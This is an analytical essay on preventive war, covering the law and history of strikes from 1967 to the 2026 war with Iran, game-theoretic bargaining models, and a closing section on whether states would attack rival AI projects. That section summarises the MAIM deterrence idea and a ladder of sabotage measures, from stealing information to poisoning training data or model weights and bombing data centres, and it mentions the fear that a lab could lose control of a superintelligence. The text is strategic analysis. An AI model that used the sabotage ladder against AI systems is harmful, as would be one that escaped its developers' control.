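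A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises not to acquire them and agrees to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If it violates the treaty, the agency can refer it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. But a violation is not an armed attack, so it does not by itself entitle a neighbour to bomb the country, though it can be evidence of what the state intends.

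A new technology starts without any such limit. Until states agree on one, a government may lawfully develop the technology even if success would let it overpower its rivals, and a frightened rival may lawfully negotiate, build up its own forces or go to the Council. Treaties take years to negotiate, so a fast-developing technology could change the balance of power before states agree to restrain it. That is a reason to negotiate early, but it does not make developing the technology an attack.

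### Israel and Egypt, 1967

In May 1967, President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt ordered UN peacekeepers out of the Sinai, moved his army towards Israel and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Arab leaders spoke openly of destroying Israel. Israel's government feared an attack on several fronts, and it could not keep its reservists mobilised for long without severely damaging the economy.

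By early June 1967, Egypt had openly deployed troops and imposed a blockade, but American intelligence officials doubted that it was about to attack and expected Israel to win quickly whoever fired first. On 5 June, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

When Israel attacked Egypt in June 1967, it told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had moved against it that morning, and it treated Egypt's blockade as an act of war. It did not initially claim a right to strike first. Its defenders turned to anticipatory self-defence once it was clear that Israel had begun the fighting. The Soviet Union tried and failed to get the Security Council, and then the General Assembly, to condemn Israel. Some lawyers take these failures as acceptance of anticipatory self-defence, but it is hard to tell which legal claim states accepted, if any, because Israel had offered several justifications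 and many states had political reasons for their votes.

Historians have since found that Egyptian commanders prepared an air attack for late May, but Nasser called it off. Menachem Begin, a minister in 1967, said as prime minister in 1982 that the troops in the Sinai did not prove Nasser was really about to attack, and admitted, "We decided to attack him."

The case is therefore less clear than its reputation suggests. DVIDS's *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, an American military news item, describes it as a "classic case" of pre-emption, with the Egyptian army poised to attack. But an army can be in position to attack when its government has not decided to, and Nasser's cancelled plan shows how quickly a government can change its mind. Under Nozick's test, a plan that the leader has called off does not count as a decision to attack. Israel's cabinet could hardly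 have known on the morning of 5 June whether Nasser had decided to attack.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that French engineers were building near Baghdad. Begin's government claimed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs to drop on Israel. The government also argued that the reactor would soon start running, after which an attack could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This was an early version of the last-window argument, based on concern for Iraqi civilians.

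Iraq had never made peace with Israel, and its purchases of nuclear technology were hard to explain as civilian research. But Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors had visited the site without reporting a violation, and French technicians would have been working there. Nobody produced evidence that Iraq had decided to attack.

Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence, and that this right had widened as weapons became more destructive. No member of the Council agreed. In Resolution 487, the Council unanimously and strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. It also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, held that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection.

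The United States voted for the resolution. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who once helped draft American letters to the Council, quotes the American view that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the capacity to injure or even destroy another state is not in itself a sufficient basis for force. Nozick had drawn the same distinction between a capability and a decision seven years earlier.

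For a decade, many people regarded the raid as a success and thought the Council had been too timid to praise it. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had a large secret programme to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid had set off this programme. Before 1981, Iraq's leaders had taken some steps towards being able to build a bomb but had not committed to building one, and the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons. After the raid, they put far more people and money into a secret effort, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

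Defenders of the raid answer that enriching uranium was slower and harder, and that without the raid Saddam Hussein might have had a plutonium bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can know whether he would have, but France and the inspectors would have made it difficult to divert plutonium unnoticed, whereas nobody was inspecting the secret enrichment programme. The raid probably delayed a plutonium bomb and hastened Iraq's decision to build a uranium one.

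The formula for expected harm includes this effect, though governments tend to ignore it. X gains from a strike only if *q*, the chance of attack afterwards, is lower than *p*. If bombing a reactor makes a hesitant government more determined, *q* could exceed *p*, and the strike would have killed people and left X less safe.

Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and hardly any government objected. Israel kept its part in the attack secret, and Syria did not want to draw attention to a nuclear facility it had not declared. Gill warns against treating the silence as legal approval, because neither silence nor expressions of "understanding" show that states accept a new rule. Syria has not built another reactor, so such strikes do not always have the effect that the Osirak strike had.

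### Iraq, 2003

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments claimed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build nuclear ones, and might pass such weapons to terrorists. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 supported most of the claims about weapons, but State Department analysts dissented on the nuclear programme.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Contrary to the estimate, they found no stockpiles, and the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in early March 2003 that he had seen no sign of a revived nuclear programme. He also told the Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors wanted several more months, so the two governments could have tested their claims further without using force.

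The United States made a legal case for invading Iraq that differed from the one most of the public heard. It argued that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, and that this revived the Security Council's original permission to use force. Just Security stresses that the case did not rest on preventive self-defence, despite the strategy the United States had published six months earlier. The argument kept the invasion within the Charter's categories, at least in form. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war, the Council passed no further resolution authorising it, and Annan said in 2004 that the invasion had been illegal.

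After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons, and it found no stockpiles. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, but that Saddam hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended. The governments had been wrong about his capability, though partly right about his wishes. Saddam had encouraged their mistake by being evasive with inspectors, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

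### Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, missile sites, commanders and nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Israel's UN ambassador and foreign minister, Danon and Sa'ar (2025), told the Security Council that Iran had secretly accelerated its work on a nuclear weapon and planned to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. They also said that Iran meant to annihilate Israel, and quoted Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, calling Israel a tumour to be eradicated.

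Some of Israel's case had outside support. The IAEA's board had just found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran had also fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, though both barrages followed Israeli attacks on Iranian or allied officials.

The evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb, let alone use one, was much weaker. Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres (2026), in *Neither preemptive nor legal*, point out that the American director of national intelligence had testified in March 2025 that Iran was not pursuing nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies reportedly thought Iran would need three years to build one. Gill found no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack.

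Israel offered several justifications. Danon and Sa'ar called the threat "imminent" and the operation the last window of opportunity to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. According to The Jerusalem Post, Gilad Noam, a deputy attorney-general, described it as part of an existing armed conflict between the two countries. *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?* reports that Danon called it a "preventative strike" in the Council. Lawyers regard that description as an admission that the strike was unlawful, although he may not have meant it as a legal term.

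The United States claimed collective self-defence, the right to help another state that is defending itself. Its letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires argued that it would be catastrophically dangerous to assume Iran would leave a nuclear device unused. This argument reverses the burden of proof by asking the Council to act as though Iran would attack unless someone could rule it out, rather than showing that Iran was going to attack. Nobody can rule out what a government may do with a weapon it does not yet have.

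Iran's ambassador called the attacks aggression and reminded the UN of the Security Council's resolution on Osirak, The New Region reported in *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). Several Western governments were more guarded than in 1981. France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence, according to Just Security. Lawyers quoted in Prothom Alo's *Debate rages over legality of Israel's attack on Iran* worried that such statements tacitly supported a reading of the law that most of them reject.

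Legal opinion was mostly against Israel's attack on Iran. Milanovic thought it "almost certainly illegal" on the known facts, but an article on its legality in the Lieber Institute series defended it as a lawful response to an imminent attack. A Völkerrechtsblog post applied the strict last-window test and found no concrete evidence that Iran's leaders were committed to a nuclear attack, or that June 2025 was the last chance to prevent one.

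President Trump said that the American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but according to Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres, the strikes set it back by months. Trump's claim is also hard to reconcile with what his government told the Council in March 2026, that Iran had massively expanded its missile production since the strikes to shield its efforts to rebuild the nuclear programme. If so, the strikes did not remove the danger, and Israel's last window for action was not its last. A defender of the strikes could reply that Israel had a later chance to act only because it had struck when it did. That may be right, but a state that accepts this reply should expect to strike repeatedly, and should take all those strikes into account when deciding whether to launch the first.

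### Iran, 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing Khamenei on the first day. Israeli and American officials spoke of imminent missile and nuclear threats. In a letter dated 10 March 2026, the US Permanent Representative also cited protecting US forces in the region, defending Israel and maintaining the free flow of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

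There was little public evidence that Iran was about to attack. The Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) noted that no government had presented any in detail. Shortly before the war, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not then enriching uranium but was trying to reach the point where it could. On 17 March, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation". Diplomacy was also still under way when the war began, and Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. The campaign group DAWN (2026) argued that weeks of military build-up and three rounds of talks were inconsistent with a necessity leaving "no moment for deliberation".

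The American justification changed as the war went on. In its letter of 10 March, the United States argued that any analysis of imminence had to consider Iran's conduct since 1979, including the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran and attacks by groups that Iran supported. Past conduct is relevant to what a government is likely to do, but it cannot show that an attack is about to happen, because the same history could have been cited in any of the previous ten years.

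By 21 April, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, had stopped relying on imminence. In a statement reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library, he argued that the war had begun before February, because years of attacks by Iran and its allies on American forces and Israel had created an armed conflict. In his view, such a conflict ends only when military operations have closed with some stability and permanence, and the lull after June 2025 was merely a ceasefire for negotiations that failed. Rubinstein concluded that a state in an ongoing conflict need not show again that an attack is imminent or that force is necessary. He added that the February attack would meet the tests of necessity and proportionality anyway.

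Some lawyers defend the theory. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) cites law professor Geoffrey Corn's argument that if the two countries were already in an armed conflict, it does not matter whether Iran posed an imminent threat just before the attack. The argument has some merit. A state under repeated attack should not have to prove its case again after every lull, or its enemy could avoid any serious response by spacing out its attacks.

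Just Security published a detailed reply to this theory. Trump had declared an "Official END" to the war of June 2025, and the State Department had later listed it among the wars he had ended. More importantly, the theory confuses the law on when a state may resort to force with the law on how it must behave once fighting has started. For the second purpose, lawyers define armed conflict very broadly so that the Geneva Conventions protect as many people as possible. The capture of a single soldier can be enough. It would be strange if a definition meant to protect prisoners also gave the captured soldier's country a right to full-scale war. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but few would argue that this made the invasion of 2022 lawful.

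Rubinstein also relied on a speech by an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan. But Egan was discussing armed groups, and only cases where a state had *lawfully* resorted to force and hostilities had not ended. Rubinstein extended Egan's principle to states. He blamed Iran for starting the conflict but did not say exactly when it began, which makes it hard to check who attacked first.

The ongoing-conflict theory would do more to permit preventive war than any loosening of the imminence requirement. If X and its growing neighbour had exchanged fire over their border last year and then stopped, X could claim that the conflict had only paused and bomb the neighbour's arms factories, even if the neighbour was not planning an attack. Most governments that fear a rival enough to consider war have had a clash of this kind with it.

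Other governments disliked the war but were slow to call it unlawful. Most of the Security Council's fifteen members did not explicitly condemn the United States and Israel on the day of the attack, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). Just Security reports that Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation to avoid taking part in a war they considered illegal. L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran* quotes Iran's ambassador rejecting both "preventive attack" and "imminent threat" as justifications.

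It is too early to know how the war has affected Iran's nuclear ambitions. By mid-March it had killed more than a thousand people, including about 170 at a school hit by American missiles, and had displaced millions in Iran and Lebanon. Iran attacked its neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, although keeping the strait open had been one of the war's stated aims. A ceasefire followed, but in June Iran accused the United States of breaking it with new air strikes, as its state broadcaster reported in *'Criminal' US strikes clear breach of international law, makes ceasefire 'meaningless'* (Press TV, 2026). In mid-August, *Iran's Conditions for Reopening Hormuz and International Law* (Schmitt, 2026) was still analysing Iran's terms for reopening the strait.

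The attack's planners could have foreseen at least some of this. Retaliation, a blocked waterway and a longer war belong in *C*, the expected harm of striking, so a government that counts only the people its first bombs will kill leaves out most of that harm.

### Practice as evidence

Governments have sometimes fought preventive wars, but in the Security Council they have nearly always defended them as something else. Israel claimed in 1967 that Egypt had moved first. The United States appealed to a ceasefire resolution in 2003 and to an unfinished conflict in 2026. These defences matter legally because the Court also held in the Nicaragua judgment that when a state breaks a rule but appeals to an exception within it, the state's attitude tends to confirm the rule rather than weaken it. A government that thought preventive war was lawful would not need to claim that the enemy's attack was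 imminent or had already begun.

The rule could still change, but Gill notes that most lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, which a few states cannot set aside by agreement among themselves. A new exception for nuclear programmes would therefore need the acceptance of nearly all states. He allows that states sometimes excuse a use of force without calling it lawful. His possible examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps the Syrian raid. He argues that in each case a negotiated settlement had almost no prospect and the force was limited to the emergency. He doubts that the campaign of June 2025 met either condition, since talks were continuing and Israel had also attacked Iran's military leaders and scientists.

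The cases also show something about how well governments judge threats, though they are a poor sample. Analysts overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2003 after underestimating its secret programme before 1991, so they err in both directions. We know about both errors because inspectors could look for buildings, equipment and chemicals. But Luban noted that a strike leaves no way to learn whether the rival would have attacked, while a government that holds back eventually learns something about this. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. China has now had nuclear weapons for six decades without using them. This is one fact in favour of waiting, and governments seldom mention the case when they argue for a strike.

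How other states react to a strike is weak evidence of whether it was right. The UN Security Council condemned Israel for destroying an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but almost no state objected when Israel destroyed a Syrian one in 2007. Syria's government kept quiet because it had been hiding the building, which has no bearing on whether Israel was entitled to bomb it.

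## Bargaining models: why a power shift can cause war without any planned attack

A state can have a reason to fight a growing rival even when it is certain that the rival will never attack, though governments nearly always justify a preventive war by pointing to an attack they say is coming. Political scientists explain that reason with bargaining models, which treat war as one way of dividing something that two states both want.

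### Why states fail to make a deal

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. He imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all the money. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gave each at least $31. Similarly, if states in a dispute could foresee the likely result of a war, they could agree on terms that reflected it and avoid the losses of fighting.

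To explain a war, we therefore need to know why the two sides did not find a deal that both preferred, as well as why a state expected to gain by fighting. Fearon thinks there are two main reasons. States may hide their strength or determination and bluff to get better terms, so that neither knows what the other would accept. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which both would prefer some deal to war, but one of them would have reason to break it later and no authority could stop it. He also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but doubts that these explain much, because states can usually offer money or other concessions to compensate.

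Fearon classes preventive war as a commitment problem. In his account, a rising state has every reason to buy off a declining rival while the rising state is still weak. But the declining state may want more than the rising state can give it immediately, and it cannot rely on promises about the future. The usual explanation is that the declining state fights now because its rival might attack once it is stronger. Fearon objects that war would still be costly for the stronger rival, which could probably get what it wanted by bargaining.

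### A worked example

State A is stronger than its growing neighbour, B. In each of two periods, they divide a good worth 1, such as the income from a shared oil field. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole good from then on. A would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second. Both governments know all these figures.

In the later period, fighting would be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A. B sets the terms once it is stronger, so it offers A 0.2 and keeps 0.8. A accepts because it could do no better by fighting. B does not attack either, since a war would give it only 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

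To keep the peace now, B can offer A at most the whole good for this period. A would then get 1 now and 0.2 later, or 1.2 in total. A war now would settle both periods and give A 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3, so A strikes.

| | A's total | B's total | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Peace without a binding promise | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 0.35 later | 1.35 | 0.65 | 2.0 |

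If B could bind itself to give A any share between 0.3 and 0.5 in the later period, both would be better off than if they fought. But once B is stronger, it will want to offer only 0.2, and A will have no better choice than to accept. A can foresee this, so B's promise is worthless unless someone can enforce it.

A's own inability to commit also matters. Suppose A could bind itself to fight in the later period unless B gave it 0.35. B would agree, because that would leave it with 0.65, compared with 0.6 after a war. A would then have no reason to strike now. But B knows that A would not fight a war worth 0.2 when it could get the same amount in peace.

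### A motive that is not self-defence

In the example, the probability that B attacks is zero in both periods. A is certain of B's intentions and does not think B is unusually aggressive. As Fearon puts it, a declining state in this position fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. A has a motive for war but cannot claim self-defence, because there is no attack to prevent.

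If there is no chance of attack, there is no expected harm for a strike to reduce, so the strike is also unjustified on the simple probability view, however little weight A gives to B's losses. Nozick and a defender of the simple view can therefore agree about this case, though they disagree about a rival that might attack. A government that confuses the two cases may count its loss of bargaining power as the harm of an invasion.

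Whether B would wrong A later without attacking depends on what they are dividing. A has no complaint that could justify killing people if B uses its strength to get a better price for its oil. But if B sends troops into one of A's provinces and leaves A to decide whether to resist, that is aggression even if nobody fires a shot. Fearon's model covers both cases, since the stronger state can change the status quo and the weaker one must then accept the change or go to war. Seizing a province, however, would take a further decision that B has not yet made. A is also in a weak position to complain about hard bargaining, because it now uses its own strength to take the whole good.

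Fearon applies the argument to the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia after Kuwait, he writes, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to raise prices and put pressure on countries that depended on that oil. Preventing this may have been a motive for the war, but the Security Council had authorised force because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. A state can have a justification for war even when its motive for fighting would not justify it.

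Fearon's other main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria, but it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought would endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a war while it was weaker, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but he does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

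The models also bear on necessity. If A would strike only because it cannot rely on B's promise, anything that made the promise reliable would remove the motive without killing anyone. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, a practice known as compensation. A state that attacks before exploring such arrangements has not shown that force was its only choice, even if it could not trust its rival's word.

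Concessions can make things worse when they give the rival more power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have thought essential to the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war, although both may have preferred a limited deal that Stalin could be trusted to keep.

### How large a shift has to be

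Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, looked for a condition that would hold whichever side sets the terms. He compares two quantities. One is how much the rising state gains, between now and later, in what it could secure for itself by fighting. The other is the bargaining surplus, the part of the good that remains after we subtract what each state could secure by fighting now. Peace is impossible if

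(B's value for war later) − (B's value for war now) > bargaining surplus

The example above does not meet this condition. B's value for war rises by only 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, while the surplus that the two states save by not fighting is 2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. A strikes only because B sets the later terms and offers the least that A will accept. B would give up as much as 0.4 to avoid fighting later. If A could get that much, peace would be worth 1.4 to it and it would not strike.

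A larger shift rules out this solution. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2. War now is worth 1.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so the surplus is again 0.2. B's value for war rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a gain of 0.4, which exceeds the surplus. Even if A got the best terms B would ever accept later, it would have only 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, less than the 1.5 it gets from war now, so it strikes whatever its bargaining power.

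For two states that expect to deal with each other indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition becomes simpler. Let *d* be the fraction of the good that a war destroys and Δ the rise in the growing state's chance of winning. War follows if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war destroys a fifth of the good, the growing state's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points to cause a preventive war. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. This helps explain why a state might consider attacking a rival before it gets nuclear weapons but not afterwards. However, the motive depends on the state believing that the early war will do fairly little damage.

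Powell shows that advantages from striking first work in the same way. A state that keeps talking gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power in the enemy's favour. Suppose that attacking adds 15 percentage points to a state's chance of winning and being attacked takes away 15, while war destroys a fifth of the good. Under any division of the good, at least one side would then do better by attacking. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this problem as strategically equivalent to the usual account of preventive war. If they are right, the models provide no basis for treating preemptive and preventive force differently in morality or law.

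Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. European leaders held extreme views about them in July 1914, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

Powell also describes a motive for war that does not require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state might prefer one war to paying indefinitely. In his model, if two states together spend 20% of their resources on deterring each other and a war would destroy only 15%, at least one of them would rather fight. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Powell infers that Eisenhower thought deterrence would work but might cost too much. By the end of 1954 Eisenhower had approved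 a policy that rejected preventive war.

Here the rival may be less innocent than B in the worked example, because it might attack if the other state disarmed. But a state does not have to go to war to prevent an attack that deterrence will prevent, and saving the cost of an army is a weak reason for killing people who are not morally liable to be attacked.

### Programmes that a rival cannot see

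The worked example assumes that A knows how strong B will become. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments a state chooses to make, which its rivals may not be able to observe. If A can see every investment, it can threaten to attack before B completes a dangerous one, so B has no reason to begin and there is no war. But if B can hide its investments, it may try to finish a weapon before A finds out, and A may strike without conclusive evidence that B is building one.

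Suppose, in a simple game, that A would lose 10 if B finished a weapon. B would gain 10 from the weapon, less 3 for building it. If A struck, A would lose 2 and B would suffer a fixed amount of damage, whether or not B was building. If A can watch B's laboratories, it will strike once B starts work, so B does not start.

If A cannot see into the laboratories, the only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. If A never struck, B would build the weapon. If A always struck, B would not waste its money on building, and A's strikes would be pointless. A is indifferent between striking and waiting when B builds with probability 20%, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. B is indifferent about building when A strikes with probability 70%, since B then has a 30% chance of completing a weapon worth 10. Because A cannot tell when B is building, 80% of its strikes hit B when it has no programme.

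Better bombers would not prevent mistaken strikes. If a strike reduced A's payoff by only 1, B would build just 10% of the time, but A would still strike 70% of the time, and 90% of its strikes would be mistaken. This share would be lower if A had some evidence about B's activities. The game nevertheless shows why a state with great striking power may attack a rival that is building nothing, as the United States did in 2003.

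The threat of preventive war also does some good in this account. When A can see B's investments, its threat keeps B from building the weapon, and nobody dies. A defender of preventive war could argue that a state would lose this protection if it publicly followed Nozick's principle, and that is a real drawback of the principle. But A gets the benefit only if it is prepared to carry out the threat, and if bombing B for arming is wrong, the usefulness of the threat does not make the bombing right. The benefit is also smallest when A knows least, because A is then most likely to bomb the wrong state.

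Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model one state trying to build a nuclear weapon while another gets imperfect information about its efforts and progress. Unless they reach a deal, the second state waits until the weapon seems close to completion, then attacks. Both the timing of the programme's advances and the timing of their discovery are random. The result may be a bomb that surprises everyone, a crisis over a suspected advance, or a "mistaken" preventive war against a programme that was not as close as it seemed.

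Governments that wait in this way think a rival is about to complete a weapon, not that it is about to attack, although they can sound as though they are respecting the requirement of imminence. Bas and Coe prove that, in their model, no war occurs after the rival has acquired nuclear weapons, because the observer offers better terms and the rival accepts them. The observer therefore goes to war to avoid making those concessions rather than to prevent an attack.

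In later work, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to agree on a deal to stop a programme either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous to the state with the programme, although it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict rather than sanctions. If that state expects a generous late offer, it will refuse an early one and carry on. A policy of waiting until the last moment may therefore encourage a rival to approach the point where an attack becomes likely.

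Measures short of war can also have unwanted effects. Bas and Coe's work suggests that better intelligence, sabotage and the ability to strike may discourage one state from seeking nuclear weapons while encouraging another, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*.

Uncertainty about future power can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know how power will shift. The worked example suggests one reason. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B's growth will stall and A will keep its 0.7 chance of winning. A's average chance of winning later is then 0.42, peace is worth 1.32, and A no longer wants to strike. A government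 therefore has less reason to fight if it remembers how often forecasts of a rival's rise have been wrong.

### Reciprocal fear

A doctrine of striking early can create a danger of attack. Thomas Schelling described the problem in 1960 as the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". It arises when two states, X and Y, both prefer peace but would each rather strike first than be struck. If X worries that Y may attack, Y has to worry that X will attack out of fear, which gives X more reason to worry. These fears might lead them to fight.

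Fearon is sceptical of this spiral. If each state wants to attack only when it expects the other to, he thinks they should be able to solve the problem by talking. He also cites an earlier paper in which Powell argued that the spiral would not occur between rational adversaries. Fearon contrasts the spiral with the case of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Reassurance does not help them, because each has a motive to shoot even if he is sure the other is peaceful.

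Mistaken estimates can start the spiral, and a doctrine of preventive war can turn them into attacks. Suppose that X and Y each have a 10% chance of attacking the other in the next ten years for reasons of their own. Both then announce that they will strike any rival whose probability of attacking exceeds 20%. Both are below that threshold, but each has a 15% chance of mistakenly putting its rival above it and striking when it would otherwise have stayed at peace.

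The probability that X attacks Y is now 10% plus 15% of the remaining 90%, or 23.5%. Analysts in Y can calculate this correctly and conclude that X has passed the threshold, and analysts in X can conclude the same about Y. The doctrine now permits both states to strike, although an accurate estimate would have permitted neither to strike before they adopted it. If Y decides to follow its doctrine, the chance of an attack on X rises from 10% to near certainty, and X has a strong reason to strike first.

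The doctrine will not always have this effect. If the chance of a mistaken strike were below about 11%, both states would stay under the 20% threshold. A threshold of 30% would also give them some margin. But each state would have to trust the other's analysts to be as accurate as this requires, as well as its own, and that would be hard for rivals.

A rule that requires an imminent attack is less exposed to this problem, though radar operators can also make mistakes. Under such a rule, a peaceful state can reassure its neighbours by keeping its missiles unfuelled and its troops away from the border. It cannot easily reassure a neighbour that would strike because the peaceful state's economy is growing, or because of what that state's next government might do. This supports Luban's worry that a permissive rule makes rivals more dangerous to each other.

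### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each state as a single person with consistent aims. Fearon says he leaves out leaders who gain from a war while others bear the losses, although he considers them very important in practice. Powell shows how much difference such leaders can make. Suppose a government controls 80% of its country's resources while in power and would get 20% if the opposition replaced it. It has a 50% chance of staying in power without a war and a 90% chance if it wins one. It would have an 80% chance of winning, and a war would destroy 10% of the disputed good.

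The country as a whole should prefer a settlement that gives it 0.8 of the good, because war is worth only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. But to the government, the settlement is worth 0.4 and war about 0.53. The government would go to war even if the rival offered the whole good, which would be worth only 0.5 to it. It could truthfully say that war serves its own interests, but not the nation's.

Costs are also more certain in the models than in real life. In the worked example, A knows that war will cost it 0.1. If the cost were more than 0.2 now but still 0.1 later, A would keep the peace. Governments have often expected short wars and fought long ones, and even a small error about costs can reverse the decision.

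Victory may not stop a rival from growing strong again. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that the standard accounts of commitment problems do not adequately explain both how a war begins and how it ends. The worked example assumes that winning now gives A the good in both periods. If B could recover and grow just as strong as before, fighting now would be worth 0.6 to A in the present period and 0.2 later, for a total of 0.8, well below the 1.2 it would get from peace. After the strikes of June 2025, the American government's own account of how fast Iran was rebuilding suggested that the assumption of a lasting victory had failed.

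Finally, A's calculation leaves out the harm war does to B. Compared with peace, A gains 0.1 by striking, while B loses 0.3. These figures would be the same whether or not the people killed in B had planned an invasion.

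## Whether states would strike a rival's AI project

State A in the worked example went to war because it expected its rival to overtake it. Some strategists think advanced AI could shift power much further and faster than an ordinary arms build-up. They mean AGI, which would match people across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed people in nearly all tasks. A government that saw a rival close to building either might attack the project while it still could. State A gained by striking but had no right to, so whether governments would attack is a separate question from whether they may.

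There is no real record of such attacks to study, so researchers have relied on history, game theory and their own judgement.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predict that rivals would sabotage any country that made a bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

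A rival would fear that a country with a superintelligence might use it to design weapons that overcame other countries' defences, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents. It would also fear that the country might lose control of the system and bring disaster on everybody. Since either would threaten the rival's survival, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rival to act before the project is complete. The leading country should foresee this and hold back, so if Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works well, no attack is needed.

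They set out a ladder of measures, running from spying to war:

| Step | What the rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages, break into their phones and learn which facilities matter |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or shut down a data centre's cooling or power |
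| Physical attack | Bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing would probably be unnecessary. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme.

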